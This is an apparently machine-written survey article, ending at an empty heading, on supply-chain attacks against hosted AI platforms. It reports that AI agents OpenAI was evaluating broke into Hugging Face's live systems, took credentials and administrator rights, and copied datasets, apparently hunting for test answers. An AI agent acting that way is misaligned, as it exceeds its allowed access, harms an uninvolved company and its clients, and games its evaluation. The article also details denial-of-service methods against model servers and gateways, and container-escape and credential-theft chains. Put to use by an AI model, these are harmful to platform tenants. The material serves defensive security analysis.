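# Supply-chain attacks on hosted AI model platforms and the effect of provider concentration

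## Hosted AI model platforms and what it means to attack clients through them

A hosted AI model platform is an online service that stores, runs or relays artificial intelligence models for many organisations. OpenAI operates one that lets outside developers send text to its models over the internet. Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models that other people have trained, is another. Few organisations could afford to train a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and running one takes specialised hardware, so most share these platforms. An intruder who gets into one platform may therefore be able to harm many organisations that made no mistake themselves.

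The company that operates a platform is its provider, and the organisations and developers that rely on the platform are its clients. The three main types of platform are model APIs, which run models and answer requests; model hubs, which offer model files for download; and gateways, which pass requests on to other companies' models. A supply-chain attack harms a target by first compromising something the target gets from a supplier. For clients of a hosted model platform, this may be a model, a piece of software or the running service itself.

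*Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the LLM supply chain much more broadly, from training data to the finished application. It distinguishes contributors, who supply data, models, code or infrastructure, from the consumers who build on these, the administrators who manage platforms and applications, and the end users. One company often holds several of these roles. Of the papers gathered for the survey, 218 deal with risks in data, models, prompts and code, and only 11 with risks in platforms.

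Whether dependence on a few providers makes the problem worse is a separate and contested question. Addressing it requires knowing what passes between a client and a platform, and who controls each step.

### The path of a request

Suppose an insurance company has built an application to summarise claims. When a clerk opens a claim, the application, which the insurer controls, assembles a request containing standing instructions, the claim documents and the clerk's question. It attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies a paying customer to the service, and sends everything over an encrypted connection.

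In many set-ups, that connection ends at a gateway, also called a router or relay. The insurer may run the gateway itself, with software such as the open-source LiteLLM, or rent it as a service. A typical gateway decrypts the request, checks it against the insurer's budget, picks a model, attaches the key for that model's provider, and often keeps a log. Whoever controls such a gateway can therefore read, alter or drop both the claim and the answer.

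The request then arrives at the model API. The provider's servers check the key, limit how much each client may send, and queue the request. Scheduling software commonly groups it with other clients' requests and runs the group on the same graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic), because a GPU wastes less of its capacity when it handles many requests together. All the requests in the group pass through the same copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The insurer is now a tenant, which means its text is on the same machines as other clients' text and it depends on the provider's software to keep them apart. The model provider may itself rent these machines from a cloud operator.

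At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Separate software, called the sampling code, then draws one token according to those probabilities. This repeats until the answer is complete.

Control over the sampling code is easy to overlook. In *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) examine who has that control in three arrangements that financial firms use. A large bank that runs an openly available model on its own machines controls the weights, but it usually takes the sampling code from a third-party package such as vLLM. Other firms rent a model through a cloud service such as Azure OpenAI or AWS Bedrock, or buy access to a specialised financial model from its maker. Neither kind of firm can see any of the software between its question and the answer. None of this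 is specific to finance, and the insurer with its claims is in the same position as the firm that rents.

### The path of a model file

A hospital that does not want patient records to leave the building might instead download a model that a developer has trained or adapted and uploaded to a hub under an account name. The developer controls the contents of the file, and the hub controls the accounts, names, storage and any scanning before the file becomes public. An engineer at the hospital uses a download program to fetch the file by the model's name, then uses a loading library to turn it back into a working model. The library usually comes from another supplier, a package registry.

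Loading a model is risky because some file formats can store, alongside the model's numbers, instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. The best-known example is Pickle, a standard format for saving Python objects. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that more than 100 malicious models exploiting this feature were found on Hugging Face in early 2024. Despite countermeasures, malicious models that relied on the same weakness were still turning up a year later. What such a file can do depends on the permissions of the process that opens it, and only the hospital controls those permissions.

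The two paths also differ in how quickly changes reach clients. Once the hospital has its copy, an outage at the hub no longer affects it. But if the hub deletes a tampered file, the hospital's copy remains tampered until somebody replaces it. With a model API, the provider can change the model or the software around it for every client at once, so both repairs and tampering spread quickly.

### Three kinds of harm

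Security specialists classify harm to information systems as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. An outsider who reads the insurer's claim documents or keys breaches its confidentiality. If clients store their own models on a platform, an outsider can steal those too.

A loss of availability means that answers come late or not at all. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories point out that attackers on AI systems may want to cause this loss, whereas older intruders mostly sought access and data to steal. They also describe attackers who flood a system's output with false alarms or degrade its accuracy. These are losses of integrity, because the service still answers but no longer gives the answers that the model and its maker would have given.

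Integrity is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Yao and colleagues say existing work on AI supply chains in finance looks almost only at availability, and they demonstrated an attack on integrity. Their altered sampling code raises the probability of chosen words, such as "upgrade" in a credit assessment, but only some of the time and only where the model's own probabilities already make the word plausible. In their tests, the chosen words appeared 1.8 to 1.9 times as often as before, and none of six detectors that examined the output flagged it.

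The result deserves some caution. The experiment assumes that the attacker already controls the sampling code, and it measures only how often certain words occur (in one illustration, a rise from 1.2 to 2.2 per cent), which falls well short of showing a changed credit rating. The mathematical argument for stealth also contains an error. The worked example adds up to about 0.68 on the paper's measure of statistical distance, not the printed 0.41, which puts it above the paper's detection threshold of 0.5. Since the figure is an upper limit, the tampering could still be hard to spot at those settings, but the example does not prove it. Better evidence for stealth is that none of the six detectors flagged the tampering.

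One intrusion can cause several kinds of harm. A malicious model file that runs code on the hospital's server could copy patient records, corrupt the model, and then shut the machine down.

### SolarWinds and the meaning of reach

The reach of an attack is the number or share of clients that one successful attack harms. The standard example, from before the LLM era, is the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In December 2020 SolarWinds acknowledged that hackers had planted malicious code in the service that delivered Orion's updates. Customers installed the update as they would any other, and the code gave the hackers a way into their networks.

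SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that it had more than 300,000 customers, that roughly 33,000 of them used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed the tainted version (Krebs on Security, 2020). The widely repeated figure of 18,000 measures exposure, though Yao and colleagues give it as the number of organisations "affected". *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update and that the attackers then exploited a smaller set of high-value targets, mainly for espionage. SolarWinds later put the number of customers actually hacked at fewer than 100 (The Record, *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*). Nine US federal agencies were among the victims (Industrial Cyber, *GAO scrutinizes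 federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*).

The attack reached either 18,000 customers or fewer than 100, depending on what counts as harm, and the two figures differ by a factor of about 180. Both are the company's own estimates, and it had good reason to prefer the smaller one, though it said US government bodies and outside researchers had reached similar figures. The smaller estimate also excludes customers who had to search their networks and found nothing. Even so, the gap is large enough to justify a separate measure, pass-through, which is the share of a compromised provider's clients that are actually harmed. If harm means a break-in, pass-through for SolarWinds was at most about 0.3 per cent of Orion customers.

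According to the company, as reported by The Record, the number of victims was low because many customers downloaded the update but never installed it, others ran it on networks with no outside connection, and the attackers activated their code on only a handful of the networks open to them. Not all of these reasons apply to AI platforms. A hospital can download a model and never load it, much as an Orion customer could leave an update uninstalled. An insurer that uses a model API has no installation step to delay or skip, because the provider's change takes effect on the provider's own machines. The number of victims could still be small if the attackers chose to target only a few clients.

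### Where the boundary lies

Some troubles that look like supply-chain attacks are something else, and a few that look ordinary belong under the heading.

Suppose a thief copies the insurer's API key from an employee's laptop and runs up a large bill. Although the harm arrives through the model API, this is ordinary theft, because the API worked as designed and the weak point was on the insurer's side. If the thief had taken the same key from a rented gateway that stores keys for thousands of clients, it would be a supply-chain attack, even if he used only that key. The classification depends on the route the attack takes, however many clients it affects.

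A malicious model that nobody downloads is only an attempted attack, so the number of malicious uploads does not measure damage, though people often cite it as if it did. The figure of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, for example, is a count of files and does not show how many people loaded them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden tampering with models, states that tests on models from public repositories have not so far identified a coordinated attack on widely deployed AI systems. This finding offers limited reassurance, because the report also describes the traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models.

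When a provider's faulty update breaks its clients' applications, the clients may be unable to tell for some hours whether it was an accident or an attack. A failure that no attacker caused does not count as an attack here. Accidents are still useful evidence, because a fault can spread to clients through the same channels that an attacker would use. But they are a poor guide to the effects of intent, because an attacker can choose the most damaging moment and hide the attack.

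A provider can also withdraw its service on purpose. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, would follow OpenAI's terms of service, and the contract let it cancel after a change of control. For a programmer who depends on those models, the effect would resemble an outage, but this was not a supply-chain attack, because nobody compromised anything and OpenAI acted openly under a contract.

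The cutoff never happened, either. OpenAI extended access past the deadline and on 2 December announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). A cutoff might have done only modest damage. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) quotes a post by Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, that put OpenAI's share of the tool's user traffic at about 5 per cent, though he had an interest in making the loss sound small. Programmers could also have reached the same models with their own API keys or through Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, according to a secondhand account in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

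The last hard case is a client that attacks other clients of the same provider. This counts as a supply-chain attack when the harm reaches the victims through the service they get from the provider, even though the attacker is a paying customer with a valid account and the attack looks like a dispute between clients. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found weaknesses in AI services run by SAP and Hugging Face that let them reach other customers' private models and data. The researchers were looking for flaws to report, so these cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how many victims there have been.

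A client that floods a shared service until other clients get no answers is harder to classify, because it doesn't break into anything. Calling this a supply-chain attack stretches the usual meaning of the term, but reasonably so if "compromising" a service includes using up capacity that others have paid for. The other clients lose something they get from a supplier, through no fault of their own, and can't fix it themselves. A client that overloads the service by accident is not an attacker, and neither is the provider with the faulty update.

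The table lists the main ways an attack on a platform can harm its clients. A backdoor, in the poisoning row, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger.

| Point of entry | Kind of harm | Clients at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared capacity of a model API, which one client exhausts | Availability | Clients that draw on the same capacity |
| The separation between tenants on shared machines | Confidentiality and integrity, sometimes availability | Neighbours on the same machines; at worst, the whole platform |
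| Training data or weights of a shared model (poisoning) | Integrity | Every client of that model, or only those whose input contains a backdoor's trigger |
| The provider's serving software, including the sampling code | Integrity, often confidentiality | All clients whose requests pass through that software |
| A model file on a hub | Any of the three, if the file runs code; otherwise mainly integrity | Clients that download the file and load it |
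| A gateway, whether a rented service or a software package | Any of the three | Clients that route requests through the service or install the tampered version |

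## Denial of service by one client against the others

An attacker can cut the insurer off from its model API without breaking into anything. He can flood the provider's servers with junk traffic from outside, which takes many machines but no account. He can become a paying client and use up the capacity he shares with the insurer. Or he can cause the platform's software to list healthy servers as broken, so it stops sending the insurer's requests to them. Each is a denial-of-service attack, an attack on availability. A flood disrupted ChatGPT for about a day in 2023. The evidence for the other two methods comes mostly from laboratory tests on equipment far smaller than a large provider's.

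### The flood against ChatGPT

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic at once, so blocking any single sender achieves little. OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) is a log of what appears to have been such an attack. Engineers began investigating at 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November 2023 and put in a fix at 12:41, but ChatGPT and the API were still failing periodically at 17:23. At 19:49, almost eight hours after the first entry, OpenAI attributed the outages to abnormal traffic that resembled a DDoS attack. It closed the incident the following afternoon.

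ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT and APIs affected by ‘periodic outages’ after DDoS attack* (2023). As with SolarWinds, that figure measures exposure, and the intermittent outages may not have affected all of those users. The harm seems to have been limited to availability. Kelly reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack* that users saw a message about the platform being at capacity, and that OpenAI said no user information had leaked.

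Even the provider had trouble distinguishing an attack from legitimate traffic. Earlier that week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attributed the outages to unexpectedly high demand for new services. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, but such claims are weak evidence of who carried out an attack.

Clients see only error messages, so they are less able to judge the cause of an outage. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all faltered on the morning of 3 September 2026, the companies blamed a routing error, an infrastructure fault and an outage at a computing centre, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

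A provider can discard much of a flood of traffic with little computation, because it can reject requests without a valid API key before they reach a GPU, but a paying client's requests pass that check.

### Why long answers alone may not hurt the neighbours

The computation needed to serve a request depends heavily on the length of the answer, which the provider doesn't know in advance. Researchers have exploited this with sponge examples, inputs that make a model use as much time or energy as possible. Against an LLM, these inputs usually work by delaying the token that ends an answer. Some are strings optimised by an algorithm, while others are ordinary prose that asks for a very long piece of work. The attacker's own request takes longer, but whether other clients' requests also slow down depends on how the server groups requests.

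Under the older method, static batching, a server ran a group of requests from start to finish, so short requests had to wait for the longest one. Modern serving software such as vLLM uses continuous batching, which regroups the requests after every token. As soon as one request finishes, the next in the queue takes its place while the others continue. A clerk's request for a short summary can therefore start and finish while a hostile request is still running.

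Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured how much protection this gives. They ran vLLM on a single Nvidia L40S GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, serving Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion weights, and allowed 16 requests at a time. Even when 50 to 75 per cent of the requests were hostile, normal users' delays rose by only 3 to 5.7 per cent. The time to first token, which is how long a user waits before an answer starts to appear, hardly changed. (The paper also describes the effect as a rise from 7 to 8 seconds, which would be about 14 per cent, so one of these figures must be loose.)

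The small remaining delay came from the GPU's limited memory bandwidth. For each new token, the GPU has to read stored data about all the text in progress, and the long hostile answers added to that data.

### How a full cache stops the queue

That stored data is the key-value (KV) cache. To choose the next token, a model needs intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every earlier token. The server keeps these in GPU memory to avoid recomputing them each time. Every token adds to the cache, so a request takes up more memory until its answer ends. With very long texts, the cache can take up more memory than the model's weights. Continuous batching stops a long request from holding up the group, but all the requests still share one pool of memory.

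Wang and colleagues built an attack on that pool called Fill and Squeeze. In the first stage, the attacker sends requests that produce long answers until the cache is almost full. The vLLM scheduler takes waiting requests strictly in order of arrival. If the first one doesn't fit into the remaining memory, all the others have to wait, even a smaller one that would fit. This is known as head-of-line blocking, and it stalls the queue even though the GPU has computing power to spare.

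The second stage exploits how the scheduler responds when requests in progress run out of memory. The scheduler evicts one, typically the last it admitted, and puts it at the front of the queue. Recent versions of vLLM discard the evicted request's cache, so when the request returns, the server must reprocess the prompt and everything the model had written so far. This work grows with the square of the text's length. Older versions instead moved the cache to the computer's main memory and back, over a much slower connection. By adding a few small requests at the right moment, the attacker can push the server over its memory limit again and again, so that it spends much of its time redoing work.

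The attacker can tell when the cache is nearly full by timing his own responses. As the cache fills, the system has to read more data for each token, so every client's tokens arrive more slowly. This leak is much cruder than one that reveals what other clients have written.

Testing the parts of the attack separately supports this account. Under the complete attack on Qwen3-8B, normal users waited an average of 12.1 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.6 seconds under filling alone and 0.1 seconds under squeezing alone. Squeezing alone caused no evictions, as one would expect if it works only when the cache is nearly full.

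### How large the slowdown is

The main tests also used one L40S GPU and vLLM, with artificial traffic arriving at random intervals. The table gives the average time to first token for normal users, in seconds. ExtendAttack and LoopLLM are earlier attacks that lengthen answers regardless of the server's state. Fill and Squeeze can use either plain prose or ExtendAttack's prompts.

| Model | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Fill and Squeeze, plain prose | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
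|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 (LoopLLM) | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B-it | 0.13 | 10.55 (ExtendAttack) | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 (ExtendAttack) | 5.31 | 16.08 |

Wang and colleagues report the slowdown against two baselines. The range of 75 to 742 times compares the plain-prose attack with no attack on the Qwen and Gemma models; the figure for the DeepSeek model is 68 times. The range of 20 to 280 times is meant to compare Fill and Squeeze with earlier attacks, but it depends heavily on which earlier attack is chosen. Compared with the strongest earlier attack on each model, the better version of Fill and Squeeze caused waits about 20, 10 and 1.2 times as long. On the DeepSeek model, the plain-prose version did less damage than ExtendAttack alone.

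The same numbers undercut the claim that earlier attacks are largely harmless. A wait of 13 seconds instead of 0.08 is a serious disruption, and ExtendAttack caused it without monitoring the server. The reassuring result of 3 to 5.7 per cent came from a test with 16 requests at a time. In another measurement by the same researchers, 16 simultaneous requests filled at most about 9 per cent of the cache, so the test may have left plenty of memory free.

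SGLang, a rival to vLLM, reserves memory in advance for the answer each request might produce, which lets an attacker exhaust its memory budget sooner. On SGLang, LoopLLM made users of the Gemma model wait 267 seconds on average, compared with 212 seconds under Fill and Squeeze. The evidence suggests that forcing long answers does little harm to other users while the cache has room, but a great deal once it is full.

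In each vLLM run in the table, the Fill and Squeeze traffic cost less than a dollar at commercial API prices. But when the researchers held the total number of requests constant and varied the hostile share, waits rose sharply only once that share reached about half.

A test with more realistic traffic produced much less alarming results. The researchers imitated patterns from BurstGPT, a record of about 10 million real requests, with attack traffic making up half the load. The time to first token was 136 milliseconds in quiet hours and 210 at the busiest time, compared with 80 to 150 milliseconds without any attack in the main tests. They take the increase as a sign that legitimate traffic helps the attacker by filling part of the cache. That may be right, but few users would notice either delay.

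### Quotas and scheduling rules

Providers have several ways to weaken such an attack, and most of them cost honest clients something.

| Measure | How it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each client's requests | Slows the filling of the cache | An attacker can open several accounts |
| Cap on the length of answers or of the whole text | Keeps any one request from holding much memory | Clients lose the ability to process long documents or large bodies of code |
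| Monitoring the ratio of output to input | Reveals clients that keep triggering the longest answers | Needs a history of requests before it can flag anyone |
| Filter for unnatural text | Catches many prompts that an algorithm has optimised | Ordinary prose that asks for a long answer gets through |
| Letting small requests overtake a blocked one | Gets the queue moving | Breaks the order of arrival, and an attacker can send small requests too |
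| Evicting the largest user of memory first | Hits the attacker's own long requests | Also hits honest clients with long documents |
| Fair sharing of capacity among clients | Gives heavy users lower priority | An attacker can split the work into many short requests |
| Spare GPUs | Raises the amount of memory that the attacker must fill | Expensive, and ordinary traffic can use up the spare memory |

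Wang and colleagues tested only some of these. The attack was much weaker against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which ran with a maximum text length of 8,192 tokens. Normal users waited no longer for the first token (0.13 seconds under attack and 0.14 without it), but the average time for each later token rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds, and the server still evicted requests 27 times. This supports length caps, but the model also tended to end its answers early, and the test doesn't separate the two causes.

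Extra hardware also helped. When the researchers spread a model across all eight GPUs of their server, an attack of the same strength no longer worked until more than about 80 normal users were active at once. Operators try to keep expensive GPUs busy, so they have strong reason to eliminate the spare memory that protects a server. The changes to eviction and queueing remain proposals.

### False failure signals at a gateway

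An attacker who can make a gateway avoid working servers may not need to exhaust any resource. A gateway commonly spreads requests over several model servers, known as deployments. When a deployment fails, the gateway puts it on a cooldown list and sends requests elsewhere for a set time, five seconds by default in the open-source gateway LiteLLM. All tenants share that list, so if the server really is down, one tenant's error spares the others from the same error.

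Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooldown Landmines*, found that the shared list causes harm when a failure concerns only one tenant. They examined LiteLLM version 1.99.0, released on 1 September 2026. A tenant that has used up its own quota of requests per minute can keep sending requests that name deployments other tenants use. The gateway rejects these requests without contacting the deployments, but still records the rejections as the deployments' failures. In a test with two main deployments, two rejected requests were enough to move another tenant onto a backup. The attacker needs to know the deployments' internal identifiers, which the researchers supplied in their tests. They did not measure how hard the identifiers would be to find.

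The other method uses requests that the gateway accepts. Suppose each tenant may send 15 requests a minute, but the two main deployments can take only 12 between them. In one test, the attacker sent 14 requests, within the quota, and triggered rate-limit errors at the deployments. The gateway put them on cooldown, and the victim's next request went from a deployment labelled US to one labelled EU. A cooldown can also last longer than the rate limit that triggered it. If a deployment's limit resets after one second and the cooldown lasts five, the gateway keeps every tenant off a working deployment for the remaining four seconds. Gao and colleagues call this a cooldown landmine.

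The attacker can prolong the effect with short, repeated bursts. In a 90-second test with a burst every 25 seconds, 148 of the victim's 219 requests failed, although the attacker was active for only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The test had no per-tenant quotas, which would make such bursts harder to send.

Some victims cannot use a backup server in another region. A hospital, for example, may have to keep patient data within one region. When the attack put every permitted deployment on cooldown, a gateway with an out-of-region backup broke the victim's location rule in all 20 trials. With the backup switched off, the victim got no service in any of the 20 trials.

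A loss of availability can turn into a loss of integrity. Gao and colleagues had five voters answer multiple-choice questions and took the most common answer as the group's decision. The attacker controlled one voter, which always gave the same answer, and used rejected requests to cut the other four off from their models. In all eight cases where the group had previously agreed on a different answer, the attacker's answer won. Requiring at least three valid votes prevented this, but the group then reached no decision.

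The researchers tested a different fix for each route. The simpler one marks rejections caused by a tenant's own quota, so the gateway doesn't count them against a deployment. The other gives each tenant its own record of rate-limit errors but keeps a shared record for real server faults. In five paired runs, each with 12 victim requests sent after the main deployments had recovered, the standard version of LiteLLM sent 54 of the 60 requests to a backup, while the version with separate records sent none.

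However, with separate records, each tenant has to discover an exhausted limit for itself. With 64 tenants, the median number of requests that reached overloaded deployments rose from 15 to 209. Separate records may also slow recovery from real faults. With four tenants, 13 of 40 requests succeeded immediately after a fault cleared, compared with 35 of 40 in the standard version, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Shortening the cooldown to one second is easier and also restored the victim's service, but it released the attacker from his cooldown too.

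Most of these experiments used servers that imitated a model provider, but the researchers confirmed the exclusion with real models running on vLLM. They had not yet told LiteLLM's developers about the problem when they wrote the paper. Kong, another gateway, showed a similar effect, but only with an optional health-checking feature switched on. Regular test requests to the servers ended the effect after about nine seconds.

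Each attack affects the tenants of one gateway installation. At the University of Minnesota, which Gao and colleagues cite as a LiteLLM user, the tenants are teams within the same institution. On a rented gateway, they could be unrelated companies.

### From a test server to a provider's fleet

A large provider runs many copies of a model and spreads requests among them. A client who fills the cache on one server slows only the requests sent to that server, and he normally can't choose which server it is. To slow everyone, he would have to fill the caches on most of the servers. If the threshold of about one half held at that scale, he would need to send roughly as many requests as all the honest clients together.

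Money might not be the main obstacle. At less than a dollar per server, attacking a thousand servers like the one in the test would cost under a thousand dollars if the cost grew in proportion. Larger models and caches would raise the cost. But traffic that matched a major provider's entire load would be hard to hide, and the attacker would need many accounts to get around per-account limits. Providers can also reserve capacity for particular clients, add servers and write their own scheduling rules. The single-GPU tests don't reproduce any of these measures.

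Wang and colleagues came closest to such a fleet when they worked with an industry partner on two copies of a much larger model, each running on eight GPUs. For safety, they observed the system without attacking it. Their method of estimating how full the cache was had been right 87 per cent of the time in the laboratory. It was right 77 per cent of the time on one production copy and 68 per cent when a gateway alternated between the two. An attacker could therefore still get the signal he needs in production, at least on a small scale, but the experiment did not measure how much damage he could do with it.

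*ThinkTrap* (2025) makes a far stronger claim. It describes an attack that sends a model into extremely long or endless reasoning, and evaluates it on several commercial services. According to the paper, the attack can cut a service's throughput to as little as 1 per cent of normal, even within a limit of ten requests a minute. That is plausible for a single server or a small service, but hard to believe for a large provider's whole fleet, where ten requests a minute would be a negligible part of the traffic.

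Adding servers to a gateway's pool protects it more against bursts of traffic than against rejected requests. In tests with two to eight mock servers, bursts slightly below the pool's total capacity never put every server on cooldown, and bursts above that capacity always did, so disabling a larger pool requires a larger burst. The attack with rejected requests took only one request per server. About a hundred such requests might therefore disable a pool of a hundred servers, provided that the attacker knew every server's identifier and could send all the requests within the few seconds that a cooldown lasts.

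## Failures of isolation between clients

A client who overloads a shared platform can delay other clients' answers, but to read or change them, the client has to defeat tenant isolation, the barriers that stop one client from seeing or altering what belongs to another. These barriers include the software that separates programs on one machine, the rules about which machines may connect to each other, and the permissions attached to each account.

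Clients are harder to isolate from each other on AI platforms because most of what these platforms offer depends on running code that clients upload. A photo storage service can treat every upload as inert data, but a hub that lets visitors try out a model has to load the model's file, and loading a Pickle file can run hidden code. Datasets may also need code to unpack them, and hosted apps are themselves programs.

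### From an uploaded file to the whole platform

Platforms commonly run each client's code in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and restricts what the program can see of the machine. Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, so they need fewer resources than virtual machines, which each have their own operating system, but they also isolate clients from each other less strongly. Many platforms use Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine in the cluster is called a node.

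An attacker starts by uploading a model, dataset or app that contains hostile code and getting the platform to run it. This gives him control of only his own container, which the platform already lets him use. He then looks for a way out, such as a flaw in the container software or an internal service that the container shouldn't be able to reach over the network but can.

An attacker who gets outside the container looks for credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to identify themselves to each other. A platform credential can give access to things that no client's credential would, such as the storage that holds every client's private models. It may also give access to the container registry, which stores the packaged programs the platform runs. If the attacker can read the registry, he can copy other clients' programs. If he can also write to it, he can replace them,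 and the platform will run his versions under the clients' names.

The number of clients at risk depends mainly on what the stolen credentials give access to. An attacker with a credential shared between clients can get from a single container to the whole platform, but if each credential works for only one client, the attacker has to break in again for every victim.

### What Wiz reached in 2024

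The security company Wiz tested this chain on Hugging Face. Its researchers altered a copy of GPT-2, an openly available model, so that loading it would run their code. When they uploaded it as a private model and sent it a request through the Inference API, Hugging Face's service for trying out models, the code ran. Hugging Face already scanned Pickle files and labelled those it considered dangerous, but it still ran them because many users depended on the format.

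The container could reach a service that gives each machine in Amazon's cloud its identity. Using the identity of the machine running the container, the researchers could list the other containers in the cluster and read secrets stored there. They showed that they could use these secrets to move further through the cluster, and said a malicious intruder might have used them to reach other customers' data.

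Wiz's researchers also examined Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that hosts apps. A running app was well isolated, but the system that built it from its source files was not. That system was connected to a container registry that also served other customers, and the researchers could have read or overwritten every program in it. They reported no change to any customer's program. Wiz recommended blocking containers from reaching the identity service and requiring a login for internal registries, and it worked with Hugging Face to reduce both risks.

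Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers got around container isolation at Replicate, another company that runs uploaded models, through the network and without breaking out of their container. Their container shared a network connection point with a neighbouring container, which had an open, unencrypted connection to a database holding the queue of requests from many customers. The researchers inserted their own commands into that connection, diverted a request, read the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer.

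Wiz showed that one Replicate account could read and alter another's traffic. It tested this on a request from a second account of its own, so the experiment did not touch a real customer. According to Wiz, an attacker could have done the same to all of Replicate's customers. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it promptly. Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

The researchers made a larger claim that August at the Black Hat security conference, where they also presented their work on SAP AI Core, the business software company's service for running AI models. In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), Hillai Ben-Sasson of Wiz says the team "accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts" such as models, datasets and code. Wiz's own accounts of Hugging Face and Replicate mostly describe what an attacker could have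 reached. The difference may come partly from the inclusion of SAP, or from using "accessed" loosely for files that the team could have opened but didn't. Wiz's more cautious accounts are the better guide to what happened at Hugging Face and Replicate.

Wiz sells cloud security products, some of which Hugging Face adopted after the research, so Wiz had a commercial interest in making the danger sound serious. The technical findings don't depend on that interest, since the providers accepted them and, according to TechTarget, addressed the flaws at all three platforms. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, concluded more broadly that containers alone don't separate tenants securely enough.

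### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Two years later, intruders followed much the same chain on Hugging Face's live systems, this time without permission. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) traces the entry to a malicious dataset. The intruders used two weaknesses in the platform's automatic processing of uploaded datasets to run code on one of its machines. They gained control of the machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the intruders were AI agents it was evaluating.

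Hugging Face's more detailed timeline, published on 27 July, corrects the account of how the intruders got in. The summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) shows that only one of the two weaknesses let them run code. The other made the dataset software return files from its host machine, including secrets and the software's own source code. A platform can thus lose credentials before any hostile program has run, because a trusted program reads the wrong file.

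Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the intruders over four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. The intruders were active inside its infrastructure for about two and a half of those days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal blog. Most of the actions failed, but an automated intruder can keep trying after thousands of failures.

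Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

#### Which clients the intrusion harmed

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer or partner data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said it had verified that its own container images and published software packages were clean.

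By 27 July the company had concluded that the only customer content the intruders had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the tests that OpenAI's agents were trying to pass. It also found that the only customer records they had read were technical data about searches of the dataset service. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) cites a review that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compiled with Hugging Face's input. According to that review, the agents extracted parts of three datasets from a private repository. The two counts may be compatible, since the intruders could have opened five datasets and copied parts of three.

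The figure of five also greatly understates how far the intruders got. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds an internal database, production clusters and a small set of source-code repositories to the list. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article by a security vendor, reports that the agents gained administrator rights over multiple clusters.

The vendor also found that the agents had stored working material, including files taken during the break-in, in two public repositories on Hugging Face itself. The vendor's monitoring system listed 544 objects there and retrieved 510 of them. Anyone else who found the repositories while they were public could presumably have done the same, so counting only what the intruders read may understate the exposure.

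If harm means that an intruder opened a client's stored content, the attack harmed at most five of the platform's clients, one for each dataset opened. As with SolarWinds, very little of the compromise passed through to clients. This seems largely due to the intruders' aim, which was to find test answers. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud in a mode that only simulates the result. A thief of private models with the same administrator rights would have had little reason to stop at five datasets. The attack also made work for clients the intruders never touched, because Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts as a precaution.

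### Apps that share a container with strangers

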